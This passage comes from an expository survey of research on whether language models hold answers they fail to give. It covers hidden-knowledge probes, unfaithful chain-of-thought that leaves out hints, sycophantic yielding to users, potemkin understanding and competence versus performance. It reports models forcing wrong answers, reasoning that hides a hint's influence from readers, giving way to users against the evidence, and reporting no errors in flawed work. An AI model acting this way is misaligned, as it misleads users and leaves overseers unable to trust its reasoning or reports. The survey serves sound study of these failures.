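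The researchers sorted the questions in a way that makes these gains look larger. In one group, the model gave the same wrong answer to each question at least half the time. A majority vote would score close to zero on this group, so any method that sometimes picks another answer would do better. Still, the probe had to pick the right answer from among the wrong ones, which it could not do just by recognising an easy question. Probes trained on one task rarely worked better than the model's output probabilities on tasks that needed different skills, so they were not detecting a general signal of truth.

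Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea into a measure of hidden knowledge. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

They calculated K from the model's outputs, such as the probability of generating each answer, and from a probe's scores. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the probe's K exceeds the best K from the outputs. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, which makes the question harder than it looks. Gemma 2 9B gave these results:

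| Answer | Right or wrong | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | Wrong | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Right | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | Wrong | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | Wrong | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | Wrong | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Right | about 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The generation probabilities rank three pairs correctly, for a K of 0.375, and the probe ranks all eight correctly, for a K of 1. But the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right. A K of 1 means that every right answer scored higher than every wrong one, which can happen when all the scores are low.

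The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best K from the outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Asking the model whether a given answer was true worked better than using its generation probabilities, so the model could recognise some correct answers that it failed to produce.

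On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. Luck could account for some of these, since the right answer to a question with only four different wrong answers would come first by chance one time in five. The researchers also had to supply the missing answer before the probe could score it. This is more like recognising a name on a list than recalling it, and someone who could only recognise the name would usually say they had half forgotten it.

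Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the samples whenever the model had failed to generate it raised accuracy to 32.0%. Much of the hidden knowledge was therefore unusable in practice, because the model had not generated the correct answer for the probe to choose.

These questions called for short factual answers. When a model has written 68 and then answers C, the 68 is already in the text it processes, so a probe that finds it in the activations may only be detecting the written number. To show that the model had the answer independently of its reasoning text, the probe would have to find B before the 68 appeared.

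## Answers set by something other than the reasoning

An instruction, a document or a user's opinion can lead a model to a wrong answer. Sometimes the written reasoning still contains the right answer. More often the reasoning supports the wrong answer too, so a reader who compares the reasoning with the final answer sees no mismatch.

### Wrong answers that the prompt requires

Developers of tutoring software need examples of how pupils make mistakes. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to write some. They gave it a maths problem and a wrong answer, and told it to write the working of a confident pupil who reaches that answer through one plausible mistake. In one problem, a saleswoman sells a third of her vacuum cleaners at one house, two at the next and half of the rest at another, and has five left. She started with 18, but the model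 was told to reach 36.

Claude worked backwards. If she had five left, she had ten before the last house and twelve before the second-to-last. Twelve is two-thirds of the original number, so she started with 12 ÷ 2 × 3 = 18. Claude then wrote that this was wrong and that she had started with 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 36. The new expression is the old one in a different order, and it still equals 18. In another problem, Claude correctly got 10, then subtracted 6, a number with no basis in the problem, to reach the required 4.

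This is the clearest case of a model having the right answer but not giving it. With Claude's logic errors and Gemma's button presses, researchers had to infer why the answer was wrong. Here the reason for the wrong answer is in the prompt, the model's written reasoning validly derives 18, and nothing in the problem supports 36.

One weakness is that the prompt also contained the correct answer, 18, with an instruction not to refer to it, so Claude may have been working towards an answer it had already seen. Another part of the study suggests that Claude could often have reached the right answer without this help. The researchers gave models a pupil's flawed working, without the correct answer, and told them to continue it and preserve every mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 still reached the right answer in 32.9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 70.4%.

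It is unclear how often Claude solved a problem and then forced the wrong answer. A language model acting as judge gave the lowest score to 23.8% of the 26,584 pieces of working, but that score also covers working that made no sense. The judge also missed some cases. In one that passed the checks, Claude worked out that a driver must average 90 miles per hour, then answered 60 because he had already driven at 60.

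Models have deliberately given wrong answers, at least when instructed to, as they were here. A wrong answer counts as deliberate only if the model had the right one.

### Opposite answers after similar reasoning

A document that contradicts what a model learned in training can also change its answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested this with 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. Each question came with a plausible false answer, which the prompt attributed to a source. The study covered eight model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without their reasoning modes, under these conditions:

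| Condition | What the model saw |
|---|---|
| Conflict | Its own earlier answer, then a user citing a source that contradicts it |
| Document only | The document, with an instruction to answer from it alone |
| Own knowledge | The document, with a warning that it may contain errors and an instruction to answer from its own knowledge |

In every condition, the model wrote its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered. On the obscure questions, comparing the conflict and own-knowledge conditions gave 71 pairs in which the same model followed the document in one condition and answered correctly in the other.

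To compare the reasoning in each pair, Jeripity Venkata first removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge". A small language model then turned each text into a list of numbers, or vector, that reflects its content. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The average similarity was 0.784 for pairs of reasoning texts with opposite answers, 0.817 for pairs with the same answer, and 0.140 for texts about different questions. The reasoning was therefore about 96% as similar when the answers were opposite as when they were the same.

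That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure mostly detects what a text is about. Two texts about the same person will score high even if one accepts a claim and the other rejects it, since adding "not" barely changes the wording. Removing the phrases that credited a source also removed some of the words most likely to differ. It would be useful to compare texts that clearly argue for opposite answers to the same question, but the study has no such pairs. A second measure, based on shared word sequences, showed a slightly clearer difference between the two kinds of pair, but it has the same limitation.

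One pair of responses about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki shows the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both times that he was a Japanese astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught guitar, while the document called him a politician. Claude followed the document once and rejected it once, and the two texts had a similarity of 0.916. But when it followed the document, it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician. This new step in the argument makes the wrong answer less of a contradiction.

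GPT-4o was the exception, as its reasoning was less similar by 0.132 when its answers differed, a gap unlikely to be chance. In the pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, GPT-4o stated specific facts in the conflict condition, such as a place of birth, but said in the own-knowledge condition that it had no specific knowledge. Its reasoning therefore changed along with its answer, but that doesn't make the reasoning more honest, since a model that can recall the birthplace shouldn't say it knows nothing. The experiment's design may have contributed to the difference, because only the conflict condition gave the model an earlier answer to repeat. GPT-4o's result rests on 12 pairs. The other set-ups had between 3 and 13 pairs each, too few to show that their reasoning did not change.

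Jeripity Venkata confirmed only one outright contradiction among 2,263 answers that followed the document, a Gemini answer whose reasoning had concluded that the document was wrong.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Hint experiments show that a model's reasoning can shift to fit a biased answer, leaving no visible mismatch between the two. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning never mentioned them.

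According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary of their 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong option. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the option, and another said that it came from unauthorised access to the system. When a model gave the hinted answer and appeared to have relied on the hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

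In the other cases, the text had to reach the hinted answer in some other way, and a plausible argument would hide the hint's influence from a reader. The researchers can detect that influence only because they know what the model answered without the hint.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models and found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, a much higher rate than before. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made models more likely to discuss them.

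The figures also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the professor's opinion, a method that accepted any phrase such as "the professor believes" gave 97.3%, while one that used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave 53.9%. Models may therefore often mention the professor without presenting the opinion as their reason. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches may have happened by chance.

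Models can adjust their reasoning to fit an answer even when nobody plants a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% in one production model but was 0.37% in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. The researchers have preliminary evidence that the cause is a bias towards yes or no. Claude's lean towards False in the logic problems may be a similar bias, but there the written steps stayed correct. A model has more room to adjust its argument when it compares two loosely known quantities than when it works through a truth table.

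### Giving way to a user

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with a user against the evidence. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on questions about images. They kept only the questions that a model had first answered correctly, then had a user assert a wrong answer in one of five ways. When the assertion was in the same prompt as the question, the models adopted the wrong answer in 17% to 60% of cases on average. Simply stating the wrong answer usually swayed the models more than appealing to authority.

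The reasoning nearly always yielded to the user too. At most 0.5% of any model's responses gave the user's answer after reasoning that had not yielded. Three of the researchers checked 200 labels by hand, and their majority view of the reasoning matched the automated judges' 97% of the time, so this low figure is fairly trustworthy.

The models may not have known the answers they gave up. On yes-or-no questions about pathology images, where they gave way most, their initial answers were right only 53% to 66% of the time. Guessing would score about 50%, so many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

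Islam and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning written under pressure caused the wrong answers. They took cases in which a model had yielded to all five kinds of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, and left the user's assertion in place. This corrected 79.2% of the answers to maths problems but only 31.4% of the answers to the pathology questions. In the remaining cases, the model answered wrongly despite being given its own correct reasoning, which suggests that the user's assertion can affect the answer directly. The corrected answers may overstate the role of the reasoning, since the restored text may have stated the answer, and Garcia's tests show how strongly a stated answer can influence a model.

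Li and colleagues found far more visible mismatches when users disputed Qwen3-32B's correct answers over eight rounds. When the model first switched to a wrong answer, its reasoning still reached the right one in about half of cases: 34 of 67 on general-knowledge questions and 20 of 40 on MMLU-Pro. In one case, the user asked only "Are you sure?", and the model concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C but told the user it was D.

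With its reasoning mode off, Qwen's written text still supported the right answer in only 12.8% of first changes on the general-knowledge questions, compared with about half with the mode on. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the mismatch. But the model also gave way much more often without it, on 30.1% of these questions compared with 12.0%. Right reasoning with a wrong answer therefore occurred on about 3.9% of the questions without the reasoning mode (12.8% of 30.1%) and 6.1% with it. Most of the increase from 12.8% to about half comes from reasoning preventing the other kind of failure, in which the text also stops supporting the right answer.

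The two studies measured different things, which may explain part of the large gap between their results. Li and colleagues' judge identified only which option the reasoning concluded was right, while the judges in the image study looked for any sign in the reasoning of giving in to the user. The models and questions also differed. Li and colleagues tested two other models, but these gave in to the user too rarely for reliable estimates.

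Reasoning can also start out right and go wrong partway through. In an example from *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026), a user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks which events occur at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The right answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model favours the right answer at first. In its fifth sentence, it cites the village as a reason to lean towards the user's answer, and it then favours that answer instead.

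To find such turning points, Duszenko had the model continue its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. In one 8-billion-parameter model, 87% of the responses that followed the user contained a sentence that lowered the share of correct continuations by at least 50 percentage points. A reader could notice the change of direction in the tsunami example, but someone who checked only the end of the reasoning would miss it, because the end agrees with the answer.

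Reasoning usually makes models less likely to adopt a suggested wrong answer. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 84% of its correct answers for one attributed to an expert when it answered directly, but 21% when it reasoned first. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 16% to 25% with reasoning. When reasoning led a model towards the suggested answer on factual questions, it often contained calculation errors or invented facts that supported that answer. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) linked reasoning to more switches from right to wrong answers in Qwen and fewer in DeepSeek and Doubao.

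### Removing the influence

Researchers can distinguish these cases from a slip by removing the influence and checking whether the model then answers correctly. They also need to repeat the question with the influence in place, because a slip would usually disappear on a new attempt too.

Suppose the arithmetic model answers C in 6 of 100 runs without the remark about the professor and in 70 of 100 runs with it. The remark then accounts for about 64 of the 70 wrong answers. If the wrong answers change to D when the remark favours D, a general preference for the letter C can't explain them. If the errors were ordinary slips, adding or removing the remark would make little difference.

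The test also shows whether the model had the right answer before the user applied pressure. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) sorts responses by whether the model is right without pressure and whether it keeps its answer under pressure. This separates a model that abandons a right answer from one that starts wrong and then agrees with the user, which may not know the answer.

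One correct answer without pressure is weak evidence that a model knows the answer, as the pathology questions show. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a stricter standard, keeping only questions that a model still answers correctly when the options swap places. Duszenko asked each question ten times without pressure but kept any that the model got right more than half the time, so the set could include some it was unsure about.

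*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) tested two models on false claims that users had pressed on them, asking the models outside those conversations to choose between each claim and its correction. Both models chose the correction more than 98% of the time, and more than 95% of the time for claims they had accepted at once. Because guessing between two options is right half the time, a model could score 95% by knowing about 90% of the answers and guessing the rest. Ignorance therefore explains few of the cases in which the models accepted a false claim, although choosing a correction from two options is easier than producing it unprompted.

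## Explaining a concept correctly and failing to use it

A language model can define a concept correctly and then misuse it when a separate prompt asks for an example. This differs from reasoning correctly and then giving a wrong answer, because the second prompt doesn't include the definition. But if a model can write a perfect definition of a concept it can't use, a correct line in its reasoning may not show much understanding either.

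The main study of the problem found high failure rates in seven models from 2024 and early 2025. Its larger claim, that people don't fail in this way, depends on an assumption it did not test.

### Keystones and potemkins

Someone who can define a haiku as a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables can presumably recognise and write one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why this inference works for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. A person who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake.

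The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone. Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant text, such as a possible definition or example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of texts S for which

if f ∈ Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

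In other words, a person gets everything in S right only if their interpretation is correct. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets everything in S right but its interpretation is wrong somewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers.

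The formal definition counts even a single mistake as potemkin understanding. It treats an interpretation as a fixed function, so a person who knows what a haiku is but once miscounts the syllables would have the wrong interpretation. The definition therefore cannot distinguish competence from performance. The experiments are less strict because they measure how often models make mistakes.

### How often models misused the concepts

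The study covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone. They graded the models' 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% of them correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly by having them classify examples, generate new ones under extra constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

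The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The first figure is on a different scale from the others. Guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate so that a score of 1 means chance performance. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples. If a model reliably answers some questions correctly and guesses on the rest, the doubled figure is the share of questions on which it guesses.

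The next table undoes the doubling. The figures for each field are simple averages across the seven models.

| Field | Classified wrongly | Generated wrongly | Edited wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The models were worst at classifying psychological biases but best at generating examples of them. To generate an example, they had to illustrate two biases while avoiding a third, which is hard to do without some grasp of all three. To classify, they had to decide whether a Reddit post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people are more selfish than oneself. The correct label was the majority view of three psychologists, so some errors may come from posts on which experts would also disagree.

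The game theory prompts often required more than understanding the concept. One asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. A person who understands Pareto optimality could still make a mistake building the table. Another possible prompt could not be satisfied if read literally. It asked for a symmetric game in which no number appears twice across both players' payoffs, but in a symmetric game two players who choose the same action receive the same payoff. That prompt can account for only a few failures, since each model generated one response per concept. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 graded edits, so the overall editing figure is weak evidence about the other fields.

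### Whether models agree with their own examples

A model might misuse a concept because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or because it has no consistent idea at all. Keyon Vafa describes an inconsistent model in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*. He and his colleagues trained a model on directions around Manhattan, and its routes were accurate 99% of the time. But the map they built from those routes contained invented roads and leaps across Central Park.

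To test language models for such inconsistency, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate prompt, they asked the same model whether each text was an example. The incoherence score, again twice the disagreement rate, averaged 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04.

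The researchers conclude that the failures to use concepts reflect incoherence as well as mistaken ideas, but the differences between models don't support incoherence as the main cause. Claude contradicted itself on about 31% of its own examples, yet it had the lowest failure rates of the seven models at generating and editing. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself, but it failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks.

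In another test, the researchers took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and had it write five related questions, answer them, and grade its answers. It also graded versions of the answers to which it had deliberately added a subtle error. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer.

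The models' grades were wrong in about 31% of cases. The paper doubles this to 0.62 and calls it a lower bound on the potemkin rate, because a model may wrongly approve its own bad answer, which the test would miss. This reasoning supports 31% as a minimum for how often something went wrong, but not 62%. The paper also counts every wrong grade as a misunderstanding, though a person who understands a topic can overlook a subtle error in it.

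### Whether people who can define a concept can use it

Mancoridis and colleagues start from the premise that a person who can define a concept can use it. Models usually define the tested concepts correctly but often fail to use them. It follows that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't, and that a good score on an exam designed for people doesn't establish that a model understands the subject.

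The researchers did not test the premise that people who can explain a concept correctly can also use it. They recruited economics students and psychologists to write or label examples, but did not ask anyone to define the concepts and then attempt the models' tasks. Their evidence about people is a set of model failures they selected, which someone who understood the concept would supposedly not make. These examples show that some of the models' mistakes are strange, but not how often people would fail the same tasks.

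*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, though its author doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time. Those figures are partly too low, because the post halves all three of the paper's failure rates when the paper had doubled only one. The objection seems right for some of the tasks, since many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but far fewer could write fourteen lines of iambic pentameter on request. It is less convincing for classification, because someone who can define a slant rhyme should usually be able to spot one.

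Mancoridis and colleagues partly accept the point. They say we might not trust a student who recites the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times, so they ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone. Later performance improved only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly, and a model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

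Researchers could run the missing experiment simply by asking people to define the same concepts and giving the same tasks to those who defined them correctly. If these people failed 5% of the time, the premise would be well supported. At 30%, much of the contrast with models would disappear, and a correct definition would be weak evidence of understanding in people as well as models.

A correct definition may also be weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could detect small falsifications in standard definitions, and found 69 that every model missed. One falsified definition described interaction that "resembles a human dialog" but didn't say it was between a user and a system. In 78 other cases, both reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least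 one of the other models rejected. Sometimes a reasoning model mentioned the relevant information in its reasoning and then dismissed it. The results suggest that a model can reproduce a definition without keeping track of what each part does, though many people would miss such small omissions too.

The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, accept that explaining something is poor evidence that a model can apply it, but they hold that a model that fails may still have a sound procedure. They compare a model to a jury whose members change each day, with the new jurors reading the notes left by the previous ones. Some jurors reason well and others count how often a name comes up, but the jury must deliver one verdict. Similarly, many internal mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each token, so a sound procedure may be outweighed by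 the others on a particular question.

On this view, GPT-4o's bad rhymes show that whatever produced its explanation did not control the verse, not that it gave the explanation without understanding. It is hard to tell these possibilities apart from behaviour alone, because a model that lacks the concept could write the same bad poem as one that has the concept but in which other mechanisms outweigh it.

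### Comparing 9.9 with 9.11

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang Zhang, 2025) gives a simpler example. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger. When asked how to compare decimals, it explained the correct method and illustrated it with the same two numbers, this time concluding that 9.90 is larger. GPT-4o also explained the method correctly but got the comparison wrong.

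Claude correctly noted that 90 hundredths is greater than 11 hundredths, but then wrongly concluded that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. It also gave 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the result is −0.79.

Zhang Zhang calls this failure "computational split-brain syndrome", by analogy with patients whose brain systems can't coordinate. Zhang presents it as the reverse of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that competence usually precedes comprehension, and attributes it to three causes in the design and training of language models. First, a token's internal representation blends the many contexts in which the token appears, so a model may not firmly treat 9.11 as a decimal rather than a software version. Second, the feed-forward layers, which must produce the new values in a calculation, can only approximate exact operations. Third, training to predict the next token teaches explanations and calculations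 as separate patterns, with nothing to make one guide the other.

Claude's correct illustration counts against the first two parts of this account. The same network compared the same numbers correctly when prompted for an explanation, so its design did not prevent the comparison. The idea that explanations and calculations are poorly connected fits better, because the outcome depended on the kind of text the model was prompted to write.

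Another, more ordinary explanation for the error is that the model treats the digits after the decimal point as a whole number. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models often receive 9.11 as the tokens "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens will pick 9.11, because 11 is greater than 9. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reasoned that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 because 11 is greater than 8. Schoolchildren make the same mistake.

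### Whether the limit is permanent

Zhang Zhang predicts that the problem will persist across model families and sizes unless their architecture changes fundamentally. But the analysis excludes models that use tools or explicit reasoning, and the paper cites a proof that writing out intermediate steps extends what a transformer (the standard design for language models) can compute. With T intermediate steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. Zhang Zhang regards written reasoning as a way around the limit, so the remaining claim is much narrower and concerns what models can do without written reasoning.

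There is some support for the narrower claim. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Without code, the accuracy of every model fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors involved columns whose digits added up to 9 or 10, where it wrongly carried a one or failed to carry it. These errors occurred largely independently of each other. If a model errs on a share p of such columns, its chance of getting through n of them is

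(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that gets each column wrong 2% of the time, for example, would get a ten-column sum right about 82% of the time. This looks more like occasional slips in carrying out a procedure than ignorance of it.

Some of the errors also depend on how the software divides up the numbers. GPT-5's software splits long numbers into groups of three digits, and the model was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Developers could change the grouping without inventing a new kind of network.

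Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code. Its remaining errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result. When it miscopied, it again had the right answer before giving a wrong one. *Agentic Large Language Models* observes that models can write a correct algorithm but fail to execute it, and recommends passing it to an external program.

Evidence from inside models also weakens the claim that they can only imitate calculation. Queloz and Beckmann describe research finding that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary addition and for questions about months, days and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6, gets 14, and later converts this to February. Zhang Zhang argues that such circuits may still be coordinated pattern-matching. But a mechanism that gives correct sums across several kinds of problem is general enough to count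 as a procedure when predicting whether the model can add.

Models that reason at length can also apply unfamiliar rules far more reliably than the prediction suggests. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the original set and 90.4% on the harder second set. The claim that language models in general can never find and apply rules no longer looks tenable.

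### Newer models in unfamiliar worlds

Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of potemkin tests on models from 2026. In the nearest equivalent, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro everyday descriptions of worlds with invented physical laws. In one, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. Each model had to infer the laws, restate them precisely, use them to make predictions and review its own work. Each stage ran in a new session containing only the model's earlier outputs.

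The models passed all the required stages in 6 of 15 runs in that world, 6 of 15 in a world with Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in "Decay World", which has invented laws in four areas. Some runs failed because the model inferred the wrong laws, so these figures don't isolate failures to use a correctly stated rule. The errors in Decay World come closer to showing such failures. The models almost always predicted the right direction of change, but they often calculated the wrong ratio because they went back to using ordinary physics, even with their own statement of the new laws in the prompt. A habit from training seems to have overridden the rule, as in Gemma's button game.

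Reviewing the work didn't help much. In at least two-thirds of the runs with an earlier error, the model reported that there was none.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) found a wide gap between describing a strategy and using it in a competitive market game. Across 135 judgments, GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy about 30% of the time but carried it out only once. Under one of the five conditions, GPT-5-mini described the right strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried it out in 25.9%, which the paper treats as closing the gap, although its results also list a gap of 14.8% for that condition. The model probably described the strategy without using it in some cases and used it without describing it in others, so the totals matched by coincidence.

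### When a model grades its own answers

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, June 2026), a larger follow-up to the incoherence test, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. In each of twelve kinds of test, a model produced something with a specified property and then judged whether it had that property. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then fail to choose that option.

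Because guessing succeeds more often on some tests than others, they adjusted the agreement rate C for the rate p expected by chance:

adjusted agreement = (C − p) / (1 − p)

A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when judging their own non-examples. The average of the two is 0.78, which equals the 2025 incoherence score of 0.22 converted to this scale. The comparison shows no sign of a general improvement, although the concepts and most of the models were different. The choice of concepts and prompts may matter a great deal, since GPT-4o was the least coherent model in 2025 but agreed with itself almost perfectly on several of the 2026 tests.

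Some disagreement is noise. When the researchers ran 200 of the tests five times each, an average of 92.3% of each test's runs matched its most common result.

The researchers also compared self-agreement with how often models repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models with higher self-agreement repeated more of the mistakes, even after accounting for scores on a medical exam. A rise of 0.1 in adjusted agreement went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. With only ten models, some other difference between them could easily explain this relationship. Within individual models, greater agreement on a concept did not predict more mistakes about it.

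Much of the relationship depended on a single test of whether a model would endorse its own correct answer when the reasoning behind it was incomplete. In medicine, a model that accepts incomplete reasoning may also accept advice that omits a safety warning. Endorsing its own answer shows that the model is consistent, but it is little evidence that the model understands the concept.

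## Whether the model knows the answer it wrote

A model can correctly write True at the end of its working and then give False as its final answer. People do similar things, and philosophers disagree about whether such people know the answer. Much of the disagreement is about whether knowing something means being able to get it right or reliably getting it right. Claude Sonnet 4 probably knew the answers to the 31 logic problems it worked out correctly and then got wrong if being able to get them right is enough, but whether it knew them is unclear if knowledge requires reliability.

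### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of a language and "performance" for the actual use of it. Recordings of ordinary speech are full of false starts and sentences that change course halfway. Chomsky didn't take these as evidence that people don't know their grammar, because memory limits, distraction and shifts of attention also affect speech. He included errors that are "random or characteristic" among these influences, so a mistake of performance can recur. Claude's lean towards False could be such a mistake.

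The idea would be empty if it could excuse any mistake, but Chomsky's account of nested sentences shows how to limit it. "The cheese the rat the cat chased ate was stale" follows the rules of English, yet most people struggle with it. Chomsky's explanation is that memory is finite, and a listener has to remember each unfinished clause while processing the one inside it. "This is the cat that chased the rat that ate the cheese" avoids this problem by adding its clauses at the end. The memory limit therefore predicts which sentences will be hard. Someone with pencil and paper can also work out the hard sentence using the same rules as for the easy one.

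This suggests a test for whether an error can be blamed on performance. Researchers should be able to name the obstacle and predict from it where the errors will occur. Removing the obstacle, without doing the task for the person, should then remove the errors. Claude's logic errors pass only part of this test. A different prompt removed them, but the proposed obstacle, the length of the chain, doesn't predict where they occurred.

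Chomsky could also take it for granted that native speakers had mastered their language, and ask only what interfered with their use of it. Researchers who study language models don't have this advantage, because a model's competence is itself in dispute.

### Whether models get the same allowance

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unfairly. Researchers often compare language models to a student who cheats and so performs well without competence, but hardly ever to a knowledgeable student who panics and performs badly. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions, to avoid assuming that models have knowledge in the human sense.

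Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models at matching subjects to verbs in nested sentences like Chomsky's. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test items. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen.

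Millière and Rathkopf describe several kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's competence. One is that the test may demand an unrelated skill. For example, Hu and Frank asked models to reply 1 or 2 to show which sentence was better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, and the models often did better by this measure. Matching 68 to the letter B is a similar extra demand.

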